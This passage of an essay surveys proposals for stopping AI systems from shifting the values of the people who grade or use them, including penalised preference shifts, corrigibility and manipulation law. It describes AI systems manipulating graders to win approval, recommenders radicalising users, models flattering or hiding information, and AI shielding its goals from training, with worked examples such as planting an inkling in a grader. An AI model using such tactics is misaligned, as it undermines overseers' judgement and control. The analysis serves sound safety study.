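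Removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' tastes but didn't stop it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users come to like what they see. An accurate recommender caused more, because it showed users the same topics more often. The simulation was therefore unstable in the paper's sense. Farquhar and colleagues could not say how much of the remaining drift was harmful, because they had no account of what users' tastes ought to be.

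Some side effects are also systematic. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user who happens to be most interested in content that would radicalise them. A recommender rewarded only for interest would radicalise this user as reliably as one designed to do so. Farquhar and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

The method also requires the designer to separate the delicate part from the rest. If the grader's score rises from +2 to +4, the designer has to know whether the weight or the probability halved. If the designer wrongly assumes it was the probability, the AI gets full credit for soothing the grader. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that psychological states are hard to observe and that deciding which of them are delicate is a complicated ethical decision. Even without having to choose the right values, the designer must decide which parts of a person's mind the AI should leave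 alone.

Over more than one step, experiments generally cannot measure the quantity that the method needs. Suppose that the AI's bug fix leads to fewer incidents over the following month. The AI should get credit for how this improves later releases, but not for how it may make the grader more relaxed about the harm. To separate the two effects, the designer would have to know how a grader whose attitude came from a month with many incidents would score a release after a month with few, and no grader can live through both months. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl which rules out measuring effects of this form by experiment. A designer can calculate them in a simulation by making further assumptions, but in practice would have to approximate. A poor estimate of the grader's default values can reward the wrong actions, but it does not restore the AI's incentive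 to change the grader's values as long as the AI cannot affect the estimate.

### Penalising the change itself

A designer who is concerned about changes to people's values, and not only about the incentive to cause them, can penalise the changes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed doing this for systems that choose what people see online. They define "safe shifts", which are changes in preference they are willing to trust, and flag a recommender that takes users far from them. A crude version treats only the users' initial preferences as safe. A better one treats "natural" shifts as safe. These are the changes users would undergo with a random recommender, which stands in for having no recommender.

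They measure the distance by asking how much users would have valued the same items with the trusted preferences. If xₜ describes the item a user picks at time t, uₜ the user's actual preferences and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ the trusted ones, the distance is the expected value of

Σ (xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ)

It is large when people enjoy what they get mainly because the recommender has changed what they enjoy.

To estimate this before anyone deploys a new recommender, Carroll and colleagues train a model on records of what an older system showed people and what they chose. The model learns how content changes preferences, and they use it to predict the new recommender's effects. On simulated users, its predictions were almost as good as those made with full knowledge of how the users' preferences worked. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove everyone's preferences towards a single point. A short-sighted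 one, which aimed only at the next choice and so had no incentive to shape later preferences, pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. On their measure, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than one trained with the penalty. The penalised recommender still generated engagement.

An AI can make different choices depending on whether its objective scores outcomes by the person's natural values (those the person would have had if the AI had done nothing), penalises departures from those values, or forbids such departures. In the dynamic-reward model, a natural-shifts objective scores each step by the person's natural values at that time. A constrained objective uses the person's actual values, but allows only policies under which those values develop as they would have without the AI.

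The natural-shifts and constrained objectives both avoid the lock-in that using initial values produced when Bob started as a conspiracy theorist. Over three steps, the natural-shifts objective uses his conspiracist values once and then his natural values twice. The AI shows him conspiracy content at the first step, which scores 100, and then leaves him alone, which scores 10 at each of the other two. The constrained objective doesn't permit showing him that content, because it would delay his return to his natural values. The AI therefore does nothing at all three steps, which score −100, 10 and 10.

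In the grader's case, the natural-shifts objective selects the dry report, at +4, while the constraint rules it out and selects the plain one, at +3.6. But almost any conversation changes a person's values slightly, so an AI could be sure of satisfying a strict constraint only by saying nothing.

A penalty allows a compromise. Suppose the designer takes the grader's actual score and subtracts λ times the distance. The dry report has an actual score of 6 − 30 × 0.05 = 4.5 and a distance of 4.5 − 4 = 0.5, so its penalized score is 4.5 − 0.5λ. At λ = 1 this is +4, the same as with the path-specific objective. The plain report scores higher once λ exceeds 1.8.

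The formula can also give a negative distance, which turns the penalty into a bonus. If the AI frightens the grader until w is 60 and fixes nothing, the actual score is 0, the score with the default weight is +2 and the distance is −2. At λ = 2 the AI earns 0 + 4 = +4, more than it gets for either report. A penalty strong enough to prevent the dry report would therefore reward the AI for frightening the grader. Using the absolute value of the distance would fix this, and Carroll and colleagues say that designers could replace their measure with others.

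None of these objectives ensures that the natural course of a person's values is good. Carroll and colleagues admit that a list of safe shifts will never be complete, so their method will flag some harmless changes. It would also flag some beneficial ones. For example, if Charlie, who uses the therapy chatbot, would never have questioned his unhealthy patterns of thought on his own, the method would count the chatbot's help in questioning them as a departure from the natural course of his values.

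### True facts and changed values

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested a similar penalty in *Formal (Faux) Corrigibility* (2024). A corrigible AI lets people correct it and shut it down, and it shouldn't get around this by talking them out of wanting to. Harms therefore needed to distinguish manipulation from good counsel, but he did not know how to define the difference. As a stopgap, he proposed penalising the AI for both, by comparing a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. He called this a bad choice because it would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy with someone who would be glad to have their mind changed.

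In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes thinks that Harms understated the problem, because even plainly true information can change what a person wants. If so, the penalty would discourage an AI from telling people things they need to know.

In a comment on the essay, Harms agreed that facts can have this effect, and said he worries about an AI warping his values by telling him a series of them. But he meant the penalty to cover only changes to what a person wants for its own sake. An AI could tell him that a shop is closed, which changes his plan to go there, but it should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. He pictures the mind as having one part that models the world, which can be right or wrong, and another that judges how desirable different outcomes are. When he learned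 one evening that an accident had closed his usual road home, he took a detour, but he wanted to get home as much as before.

Byrnes then added a note to the essay saying that his objection may have been overstated. He still didn't think the stopgap would help with the brain-like AI he studies, because he had no idea how to give such a system a goal that depends on such an abstract distinction. He offered no opinion about language models.

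Harms's reply works if the penalty applies only to w. The closed shop corresponds to a change in p, and the pig stories to a change in w. An honest explanation that raises the grader's probability to 0.18 would therefore incur no penalty, even though it reverses the verdict. Byrnes's objection still applies to any penalty that measures choices or verdicts as a whole. The recommender model, for instance, infers preferences from what people choose. If a user stopped clicking on a news site after learning that it invents stories, the model could record the new belief as a change in preference.

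The stopgap has another weakness when other people are trying to influence the same person. Suppose a marketing campaign would lower the grader's weight to 25 if the AI stayed silent. An AI that warns the grader about the campaign, and so keeps the weight at 40, has caused a departure of 15 from the no-action baseline. Harms makes an exception for stories that bring the person's values closer to what they would have been without the AI, but here that means closer to 25. The designer could instead compare the grader's values with what they would be if the AI stayed silent for a minute rather than permanently. The campaign would have changed little in a minute, so the AI would barely be penalized for the warning. But a baseline that restarts every minute also misses slow drift, just as a rubric does if the grader rewrites it before every review.

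### From simulations to human feedback

These methods are particularly hard to apply when the AI is trained with human approval. Farquhar and colleagues treat decoupled approval, a 2020 proposal by Uesato and colleagues, as a special case of their approach. In decoupled approval, the AI takes one action and receives a reward for a different one that it might have taken, so an action gains no advantage by corrupting the feedback. But a grader has to read an explanation to score it, and reading it is enough to influence the grader. Decoupling would have to separate the people as well, for example by taking the probability from a grader who has read the explanation and the weight from similar graders who have not.

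Hudson (2025) applies a similar idea to remove a partly trained AI's reason to protect its current goal from further training. The AI predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could refuse all updates at no cost, and chooses by that prediction, so it gains nothing by taking steps to avoid an update. According to the 2026 conference version, *Corrigibility Transformation*, this works for nearly any goal without loss of performance. The AI would then have no reason to try to change an evaluator's values to prevent an unwelcome correction, but it could still gain by changing them to win approval for its current work.

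Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose a more ambitious change for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that include today's language models. A model's one overriding objective would be to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. The stopgap would still be needed, because people whose values the AI has changed can still give it orders and see it obey. Harms told Robert Wiblin in an October 2025 interview that essentially no training runs, benchmarks or papers had yet tested the idea in practice.

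## Judging by later values, or by every set of values at once

Under a fixed or no-action baseline, an AI gets no credit for helping an evaluator care about something new. Yet people often learn what matters to them from new experiences. Suppose a grader who has never met a victim of a data leak gives leaks a weight of 10. After reading victims' accounts that an AI had collected, the grader raises the weight to 40, although their estimates of how often leaks happen and what they cost haven't changed. If the grader now understands leaks better, 40 is the better standard. Carroll and colleagues point out that in education and therapy, beneficial influence may be the main reason to build an AI system.

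The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience strengthens this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that such experiences teach people what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and also change their core preferences or life goals. Falling in love for the first time can do both. If some knowledge comes only with the experience, no briefing could have fully informed the earlier self, and a fixed baseline leaves out something the later self knows.

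### Scoring each moment, or scoring from the end

In the dynamic-reward model, there are two simple ways to give later values authority. The real-time reward objective scores each step by the values the person has at that step:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₁) + … + R(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁, s_H; θ_H₋₁)

The final reward objective scores every step by the values the person has at the end, θ_H. Its rationale is that people judge best in retrospect, while the rationale for real-time reward is that whoever lives through a moment should judge it.

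An AI maximizing real-time reward leaves Derek alone, because if it made him a poet, it would have to count his unhappiness at every later step. With a long enough horizon, real-time reward also discourages clickbait, which gets a click but later loses the user's trust. But it fails for Bob when he starts in his natural condition, as his totals over three steps show.

| Scored by | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracies |
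|---|---|---|
| Initial values | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Real-time values | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final values | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

Over two steps, the AI would leave Bob alone, because converting him would earn a real-time total of 0 and doing nothing would earn 20. Over three steps, it converts him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of models with two sets of values, no chance events and an irreversible change from one set to the other. If the best average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it, an AI that maximises real-time reward will cause the change, given a long enough horizon.

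Final reward gives the AI a reason to convert Bob even if there is only one step. If the AI does nothing, Bob stays natural and scores the step at 10, but if it shows him conspiracies, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores the same step at 100. His initial objection isn't counted. Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary human-feedback training to this objective and suggest that the resemblance helps explain why language models flatter people or hide information from them.

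A defender of real-time reward could object that the numbers are wrong. If conversion is a disaster by Bob's natural values, the penalty for the first step should be far more than 100, and larger still if he has longer to live as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could raise his numbers in the same way, and the two could keep raising them without limit. They also question whether one can add scores from different selves at all. In another of their examples, a person prefers inaction to influence under both sets of values, by 5 to 0 before the change and by 25 to 20 after it. Over three steps, inaction earns 15. Influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because every score is higher after the change. Real-time reward therefore recommends influence that the person opposes throughout.

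Later values may still sometimes deserve weight. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She wants no nudges when she is tired but always wants them once she is energised. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would side with the later Diana and the earlier Bob, but no rule based only on the scores can favour the later values in her case and the earlier values in his.

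### Being glad afterwards

Governments face a similar problem when they nudge people, which means steering their choices by how the options are presented, without removing any. A cafeteria might list its healthier dishes first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea in *Nudge* (2008), proposed that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes this to mean that a nudge is legitimate if the person would be glad of it afterwards, given all the relevant evidence, plenty of time to reflect and no irrational habits of thought. These conditions resemble Tarsney's semi-ideal ones, but Pettigrew also specifies that the person judges with the values she has after the nudge, as on a moving baseline.

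Thaler and Sunstein mostly had in mind nudges that help people reach goals they already have. If those goals stay the same, it makes little difference whether people judge the nudge before or after it happens. Paul and Sunstein later raised a problem about nudges that change people's goals. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who prefers a child-free life but would come to love being a parent. If the government nudged this person into adopting a child, they would be glad afterward, and the nudge would pass when judged by their new values, even though it served a goal they didn't have beforehand.

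Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, imagines someone who has one chance to become a vampire and whose friends and relatives, all vampires already, say it is wonderful. Their reports are good evidence that the newcomer would be glad too, but weaker evidence that the change is a good idea, since becoming a vampire may have produced their enthusiasm. Pettigrew makes a related point with a case adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at around forty, and waiting three months would remove the risk. If she conceives now, she will love the child and be glad she didn't wait, but that is a bad reason to go ahead.

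In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the test is indeterminate for some life-changing choices, because people might be happy with either outcome. They think measures of welfare might settle such cases, although it is unclear whether the two lives are comparable. The software grader can end up in the same position. A fully informed grader would stand by rejecting the release if the weight stayed the same, and would stand by approving it if the weight were halved.

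Paul's answer to transformative choice is that discovery has value in itself. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* presents her view as saying that part of living authentically is finding out what one's choices are like and how they change one's preferences, even when they bring hardship. That may be a reason to make such a choice oneself, but it is a much weaker reason for an AI to push someone who didn't ask to be pushed.

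### Combining earlier and later selves

An obvious fix is to ask the person both before and after their values change. The reluctant parent would object beforehand, so the nudge would fail this test. But Pettigrew also describes an unhappy parent, who slightly prefers parenthood both before and after adopting a child, yet values their life much less afterwards. A nudge towards adoption would pass both times, although the person would apparently do better to stay child-free and live with a mild regret. Pettigrew's illustrative numbers below show how much the person values each life before and after the change. Someone who stays child-free keeps their earlier values.

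| Case | When | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | Before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | Before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | After adopting | 8 | 12 |

On the question of which self should decide, Carroll and colleagues point to two theories that Parfit discussed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Under the present-aim theory, people should act on their present aims and give no special weight to future ones, much as an AI does when it maximises initial reward. Under the self-interest theory, people should do what is best for them in the long run, even if it conflicts with what they want now. Parfit also doubted that anyone could evaluate a whole life from outside time, because every evaluation happens at a particular moment.

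Pettigrew's proposal, from his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), accepts that someone has to choose now but asks that person to choose on behalf of all their selves. In a blog post, *choosing for changing selves i*, he recalls writing the book after a long period of deciding whether to adopt a child himself, and compares a person to a collective whose members have different values. What a person values at one time is a local utility. The utility they should use for a decision is global, a weighted sum of the local utilities of their past, present and future selves:

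G(outcome) = α₁·u₁(outcome) + α₂·u₂(outcome) + …

Here each u is the local utility of one self, and each α is the weight the chooser gives that self. In Pettigrew's examples, the present self gets ¾ and the future self ¼. For the happy parent, adopting scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for staying child-free. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, compared with 120. Pettigrew still applies the test both before and after the nudge, but uses these global utilities. The first nudge then passes and the second fails.

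Pettigrew gives reasons for choosing weights, not a formula. He thinks people ought to give every self some weight, except selves whose values they find morally abhorrent. They might owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for them, or to a future self whom the decision will affect disproportionately. Beyond that, they are free to favour selves they recognise as like themselves, or to divide the weight as evenly as they can.

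The easiest way for an AI to exploit this is to make the later self extremely enthusiastic. In the happy parent's case, the future score of 128 is so high that, even before the decision, adoption wins if the future self gets more than 1/30 of the weight. An AI that could choose which enthusiasm to create would look for one that produces such a high score.

The grader is better protected. Suppose the grader knows that the probability of harm is 0.20, the original weight on harm is 40, and the AI can lower it to w. With ¾ on the original self and ¼ on the later one, the combined score for releasing the software is

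6 − 0.20 × (¾ × 40 + ¼ × w) = −0.05·w

which is never above zero, however much the AI soothes the grader. If the two selves count equally, the score becomes 2 − 0.1·w, and the release goes ahead once w falls below 20. Even with the original self at ¾, the AI could make the later grader excited about the benefits instead. If the later grader values them at 20 instead of 6 and still gives harm a weight of 40, the combined score is ¾ × (−2) + ¼ × 12 = +1.5. Timing matters as well. If the person gives each period of life equal weight, an AI that changes their values early gains more of the total than one that does so late.

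Pettigrew has a partial defence, because the weights belong to the person being nudged, not the nudger. If the person hasn't settled on any weights, he requires strong evidence that they would choose ones that favour the nudge. He also objects when governments, and perhaps any actor with great power over someone's life, shape ends the person hasn't set. He considers this an abuse of power, like party propaganda in schools. He doesn't base the objection on autonomy, since people may endorse their new ends on reflection. The objection could apply to an AI that a grader depends on every day, but it restricts who may influence people without improving the weighted sum.

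Carroll and colleagues also point out that even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans if people reconsider them at every decision. They add that the weights are hard to separate from the values. Bob's −100 for conspiracy content may already include how little he cares about becoming a contented conspiracy theorist, so weighting his future self separately would count that twice.

### Requiring every set of values to agree

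Economists faced this problem when studying advertising that changes what consumers want. In the working paper *Advertising and Welfare* (1976; journal version 1978), Dixit and Norman found that they often didn't need to decide whether earlier or later tastes should count. In their models, markets produce more of this advertising than is good for society, even when judged by the tastes people have after seeing it, and even when the advertiser's monopoly profits count as a benefit. The case that advertising is excessive gets stronger as the models move from monopoly to oligopoly to monopolistic competition. So judging by later tastes doesn't necessarily justify everything that shapes them.

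Shapiro (1980), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, showed that the argument can fail when there is more than one consumer. The argument assumes that before the advertising, the product already goes to the people who will value it most afterwards. But if two people buy equal amounts and the advertising makes one of them want the product far more than the other does, then by their later tastes they gain if more of it goes to the keener buyer. Dixit and Norman's analysis leaves out that gain. Whether earlier and later tastes agree can therefore depend on the details of a model.

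Carroll and colleagues propose a rule for AI that also relies on agreement. A policy is unambiguously desirable if, by every set of values the person could come to hold, it does at least as well as inaction. Writing EU_θ(π) for the expected total reward of policy π as scored by values θ, the condition is

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

Several policies may pass, so the AI chooses a Pareto-efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy does at least as well by every set of values and better by at least one. The full rule is called ParetoUD. It extends the idea of asking before and after to every set of values the evaluator could hold.

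The rule has an advantage over weighted sums because it never compares one self's numbers with another's. It only uses how each set of values ranks a policy against inaction, so a later self's extreme enthusiasm can't outweigh an earlier objection. The rule also allows some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI can persuade Taylor to become either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

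Such agreement may be rare. By Bob's natural values, showing him a conspiracy theory is always worse than inaction, so the AI must never do it, however much he would enjoy it later. Diana's scores are the same, so the trainer has to leave her on the couch. An action is ruled out if even one set of values ranks it below inaction, however weak the objection or foolish the values. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when inaction is the only option that passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

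The rule gives a veto to any values that some policy might produce, even if the AI never uses that policy. Suppose the AI fixes the bug and the true probability of harm falls to 0.06. Releasing the software then scores 6 − 0.06·w, compared with 0 for holding it back, so every grader with a weight below 100 would release it. But if the AI could frighten someone into a weight of 120, that hypothetical grader would score the release at −1.2, and the release would fail the test even if the AI never frightened anyone. A more persuasive system could be able to produce more extreme values, so the rule could forbid it from doing things that a less persuasive system would be allowed to do.

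Judging an action by every set of values at once at least fails on the side of caution. Adding sets of values can only rule out more actions, so the AI can't gain permission through persuasion, as it can with a moving baseline. A designer could exclude values that only extreme persuasion would create, but would then have to judge which persuasion is extreme and which values are legitimate, which the rule was meant to avoid.

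Requiring unanimity also permits some influence that looks wrong. In the case of the man who always drinks one unit of water less than he aims for, ParetoUD allows the AI to make him more anxious so that he drinks two units instead of one, because this policy does at least as well as inaction by every set of values he could hold. Yet his own score for his situation falls from −1 to −5. Like the unhappy parent, he gets the option he ranks higher but values his life less.

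### Preferences about one's own preferences

People also have views about what they should want, and these might help decide between earlier and later values. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call these views meta-preferences in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. Someone with racist instincts, for instance, may want to be rid of them. When Alice asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, she was saying which of her future wishes should count.

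Meta-preferences could distinguish Bob from Diana even though their scores are the same. Before any influence, Diana may wish she wanted to exercise, while Bob has no wish to want conspiracy theories. If so, each has their own reason to welcome or reject the change. Carroll and colleagues say that their model can express such preferences only indirectly, and suggest letting people score the move from one set of values to another. A grader could do something similar by writing in advance, "I worry too much about cosmetic bugs and would like to worry less." An AI that helped with this would change the grader's values in a direction the grader had already chosen.

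Franklin and colleagues warn against giving meta-preferences automatic priority, because a weak wish to be different shouldn't override a strong first-order preference. They add that some people feel their true preferences emerge when they are most emotional. The common assumption that true preferences are the ones a person would have after calm reflection on all the facts therefore already favours one meta-preference over another.

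According to a University of Bristol summary of his research project, Pettigrew will argue that second-order values don't solve the problem of choosing for changing selves. The summary doesn't give his argument, but one difficulty is that these values can change too. Bob was determined not to become a conspiracy theorist, but after his conversion he may be just as glad to be one. The earlier and later Bob then each endorse their own values, so consulting their meta-preferences doesn't break the tie. Using only the meta-preferences a person had before the AI's influence would break it, but would also bring back the fixed baseline at the level of meta-preferences, and with it the risk of lock-in.

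Franklin and colleagues also discuss preferences about how preferences form. Someone might be happy to care less about a harm after talking to the people it affected, but not after an AI had worn down their concern without their noticing. They could end up giving the harm the same weight either way, so a test that compares only sets of values would treat the two cases alike.

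## Judging how the change came about

Process legitimacy is how acceptable a value change is given the way it came about, whatever values result. If an AI lowers the grader's weight on the harm from 40 to 20, we can judge the process without deciding which weight is right, or whether the grader before or after the change should choose between them.

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann argues for this approach in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023). Ammann claims that people's values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others illegitimate, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence those changes. The word "legitimate" comes from political philosophy, where it describes how institutions work rather than whether their decisions are good. For example, a coup is illegitimate even if it produces a good government. Ammann thinks that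 judging the new values themselves leads to confusion, because the change also alters the standard the person judges by.

### Three people who came to love jazz

Ammann starts with examples. Daniel finds jazz dull and falls asleep at a concert he attends with a friend who loves it. But he suspects that the music has something valuable he can't yet hear, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. He struggles at first, but eventually he loves jazz as much as his friend does. Elsa doesn't care for jazz either. Then she joins a cult that venerates it and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it, and she comes to love it too.

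Daniel and Elsa end up with the same value, so the value itself can't be why most people would want to prevent Elsa's conversion but leave Daniel alone. Ammann's explanation is that Daniel directed his own change and could have slowed, redirected or abandoned it at any point. Elsa may have gone to her first few meetings freely, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to do any of these things.

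In Ammann's last case, Finley starts with no opinion about jazz. A recommender system shows Finley many videos about its joys, and within weeks Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about it. Ammann finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley wasn't looking for anything, the platform chose the videos mostly for commercial reasons, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to reflect. But nobody coerced Finley as the cult coerced Elsa. Ammann concludes that self-determination doesn't settle every case, and offers it as a starting point that still needs testing against parenting and education.

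A grader who reads an AI's reports is usually in a position more like Finley's than Daniel's. The grader took the job to review software, not to reconsider how much harm matters, and can't stop reading the reports without quitting. But the grader may still be able to ask for plainer reports, hand a review to a colleague or argue back. By Ammann's test, how free the grader is to do these things matters more than whether the weight ends at 40 or 20.

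Daniel's case depends on an idea from the philosopher Agnes Callard. He can't start listening to jazz out of love for it, because he doesn't love it yet. If he listens only to please his friend, his later love of jazz looks like an accident. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) and *Aspiration* (2018), Callard argues that people can act for reasons they only partly understand. Such a reason, which she calls proleptic, rests on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". The person senses that something is worth valuing, can't yet say why, and acts to find out. One of Callard's examples is a music student who promises herself chocolate if she stays awake through a symphony. The student already wants the chocolate, but it isn't her whole reason, since she would be disappointed to finish the course still listening only for the chocolate.

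Unlike a sudden transformative experience, aspiration lets people compare their first inkling with what they have learned so far and stop if the inkling seems mistaken. This idea helps in judging the change in the grader who came to care more about data leaks after reading victims' accounts. If the grader asked the AI for the accounts because they suspected that they took leaks too lightly, they were acting on a proleptic reason, and the rise in weight from 10 to 40 looks like Daniel's change. The change would look more like Finley's if the AI had put the accounts into every report without being asked.

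An AI could also plant the inkling. It might mention that experienced graders learn to worry less about a certain harm, then wait for the grader to ask how they learned it. The grader would then be seeking out the change, as Daniel did. Daniel's friend influenced him too, but unlike the AI, the friend had no release awaiting approval. Judging the process therefore requires looking at where the inkling came from as well as what the grader did with it.

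### Preventing a legitimate change

Ammann argues that AI systems should also avoid preventing legitimate changes of value, even though preventing a change does not impose a new value on anyone. Ammann imagines a society that systematically or arbitrarily stops people from taking up pursuits that might change what they care about. Most people would call it authoritarian, because it would deny its members the freedom to shape their own lives. Ammann also draws on John Stuart Mill's argument for free speech. People have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds.

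Such a harm can occur without anyone forbidding anything. Ammann adapts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value collapse", in which people replace a rich value with an explicit measure of it. They focus on what the measure covers, so they notice less of what it omits and are less likely to discover that it needs correcting. Students and teachers who concentrate on grade averages, for example, may lose sight of curiosity or wisdom. An AI that pursues the measure more efficiently than people do can make the problem worse. Someone reading job applications may notice an applicant's unexpected strength and realise that the company should have been looking for it. Software that ranks applications by the company's existing criteria will pass over that strength.

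The written rubric that protects the grader's weight of 40 is also an explicit measure. A grader who only fills in probabilities has fewer chances to notice a harm the rubric leaves out, or to question whether 40 is still right. Someone who accepts Ammann's view could still use a rubric, but would want the grader to have regular opportunities to rewrite it. Ammann doesn't claim that explicit measures always narrow people's attention, and acknowledges that they make it easier to compare and combine information. Ammann argues from illustrations, and so doesn't estimate how often graders who use a rubric would stop questioning it.

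### A route from what already moves the person

The philosopher Bernard Williams's account of reasons for action offers an older and more demanding way to connect a new value to the person who acquires it. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he argued that people have a reason to do something only if it is suitably related to what already moves them, including their desires, loyalties, projects, patterns of emotion and dispositions to value things. He later described this relation as a "sound deliberative route" from the person's existing motivations to the action. Extended to changes of value, the test is whether the person could reach the new value by deliberating soundly from what they already care about.

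Sound deliberation requires true beliefs. In Williams's example, someone who wants a gin and tonic mistakes petrol for gin. Because the belief is false, they have no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. Besides correcting facts and choosing means, deliberation can include ranking conflicting aims, or imagining an outcome so fully that one's desire for it grows or disappears. An AI could therefore help a grader deliberate by describing a harm vividly, as long as the description was accurate.

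Williams also discussed Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insists that he has a reason to join the army, although he doesn't want to and hates everything about military life. Williams allowed that moving rhetoric from Owen's father might make Owen want to join, but this would not show that he had come to want it by considering the matter correctly. The same distinction applies to a grader who cares less about a harm after hearing a stirring speech about progress. Even if the speech contains no false statements, it may have changed what the grader values without the grader reasoning its way to the change.

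Asking whether a person *could* have reached a value by deliberating is too weak a test. Elsa might have come to love jazz by listening patiently, as Daniel did, but that doesn't excuse the drugs. A better test would also require that deliberation actually produced the change. Even then, deliberation from the same starting point can lead to different values. Suppose an AI points out that the grader gave a similar harm less weight last month and approved the release. A grader who cares about consistency could lower the weight on the new harm or regret last month's approval. Both routes are sound, and an AI that mentions only one can influence where the grader ends up.

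In other cases the test seems too strict. Daniel could reason his way to trying jazz, but reasoning could not have made him love it without hearing it. The cold man in Stevenson's example of a dispute over state payments to the unemployed is a harder case. If he knows all the facts and nothing in him responds to other people's suffering, he may have no way to reach sympathy by deliberation. The philosopher John McDowell replied to Williams in 1995 that someone badly brought up might need something like a conversion to see matters correctly, and that the view they reached that way could still be correct. Williams thought that no sharp boundary separates rational thought from inspiration and conversion. His test works best where an AI and a grader start with much in common and the AI is asking the grader to follow an argument.

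### What counts as manipulation

Researchers, lawmakers and AI companies have mostly approached these questions by defining manipulation. To see what their definitions cover, suppose the grader knows that the probability of harm is 0.20 and rejects the release at a weight of 40. The AI says openly that it wants the release approved and thinks the grader worries too much. It accurately describes similar harms that the grader has accepted before, and explains why it considers this one no worse. The grader thinks it over, lowers the weight to 20 and approves the release. The grader has made no factual mistake, but its values have changed in a way that suits the AI.

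In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, researchers at Google DeepMind define persuasion as influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. A manipulator bypasses or weakens people's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Someone using rational persuasion is open about their goals and gives relevant facts and sound reasons, which the listener can examine and reject. The AI's open argument to the grader counts as rational persuasion under this definition. The researchers set aside when rational persuasion might itself cause harm.

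The researchers treat manipulation as a harm in the process even when it fails, because it doesn't respect the person's ability to deliberate. A harmful outcome occurs only if the person changes a belief or behaviour against their own interests. The researchers measured the process by counting how often a model used manipulative cues, and used changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harmful outcomes. The frequency of cues did not consistently predict how successful the model was, so neither measure can replace the other.

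In this scheme, values count only when they show up in what people believe or do. Participants rated their position on a topic from 0 to 100 and could then act on it, including by committing money. Such a rating might reflect a change in values, but a narrower record could miss it. In the original release example, the AI halved the weight, but someone who recorded only the grader's probability and decision would have concluded that the AI had not persuaded the grader of anything.

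Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if two conditions are met. The technique must have the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently than they otherwise would have. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that the prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025 and that the official guidelines on it are not binding.

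Some of the law fits the grader's situation well. The harm can fall on other people, such as the software's users, and no human has to intend the manipulation. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because training on human feedback rewards them. They also describe subliminal techniques as ones that leave people unaware of the effect on their "value- and opinion-formation". But a changed value, such as the grader caring less about the harm, isn't enough for a violation. The prohibition doesn't apply if the decision stays the same or the release does no significant damage.

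It wouldn't apply to the AI's open argument either, because the guidelines exempt "lawful persuasion". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the guidelines as defining this as presenting arguments or information in a way that appeals to reason and emotions while explaining the AI system's objectives and functioning. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) adds that such persuasion must respect individual autonomy. Under *Recital 29* of the Act, ordinary lawful advertising doesn't in itself count as harmful manipulation.

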